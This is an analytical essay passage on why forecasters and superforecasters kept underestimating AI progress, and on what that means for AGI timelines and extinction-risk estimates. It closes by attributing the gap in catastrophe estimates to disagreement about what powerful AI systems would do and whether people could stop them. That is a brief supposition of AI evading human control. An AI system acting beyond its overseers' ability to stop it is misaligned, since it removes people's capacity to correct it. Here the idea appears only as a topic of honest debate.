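Even the best short-range forecasters, human and AI, have kept underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, a forecast that Astral Codex Ten lists among the failures.

These errors might be a single mistake that shows up in many questions. If the surprises all depended on one thing, such as whether larger models would keep improving, even a well-calibrated forecaster could have been wrong on many questions through bad luck. People also compile lists of striking failures and forget the forecasts that were about right. The tournament is better evidence than such lists because its organisers chose the questions in advance.

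Alternatively, the usual method may work badly for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the present case. That method underestimates progress when it keeps getting faster. Someone who reasoned from one big idea, such as scaling laws, would have done better on AI after 2020, though people who reason this way usually forecast worse.

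Critics can fairly say that this undermines the main reason for trusting superforecasters about AI. Their accuracy on elections and wars didn't carry over to AI benchmarks three years ahead, so there is little reason to expect it to carry over to AGI in 2050. But the errors also count against critics who argue from "nobody can forecast this" to "it is probably far away". People who assumed slow AI progress because the fast forecasts were speculative have mostly been wrong since 2021.

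The errors also help the Bayesian case in one way. Because forecasters gave probabilities for events with deadlines, we know which way they were wrong and by roughly how much. A forecaster can now give more weight to fast progress, but she can't just divide every predicted wait by three or four. Winning olympiad gold needed no robots, factories or government permission, and some definitions of AGI require all three. Forecasters can also overcorrect, since progress in 2025 was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

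Forecasts of extinction can't be corrected in a comparable way. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in a passage quoted by The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a judgement of probability. The tournament's scores don't support that judgement, because accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no relation to people's estimates of extinction.

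Faster progress would probably raise those estimates, but the panel's answers suggest the rise would be limited. Its median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and 5% if progress is rapid, so becoming certain of rapid progress would raise the estimate only to about 5% if experts changed nothing else. In the Institute's smaller study, the worried group's estimate was more than 150 times the sceptics'. Most of a gap that large must come from disagreement about what powerful AI systems would do and whether people could stop them, and events have not yet tested anyone's forecasts on either question.
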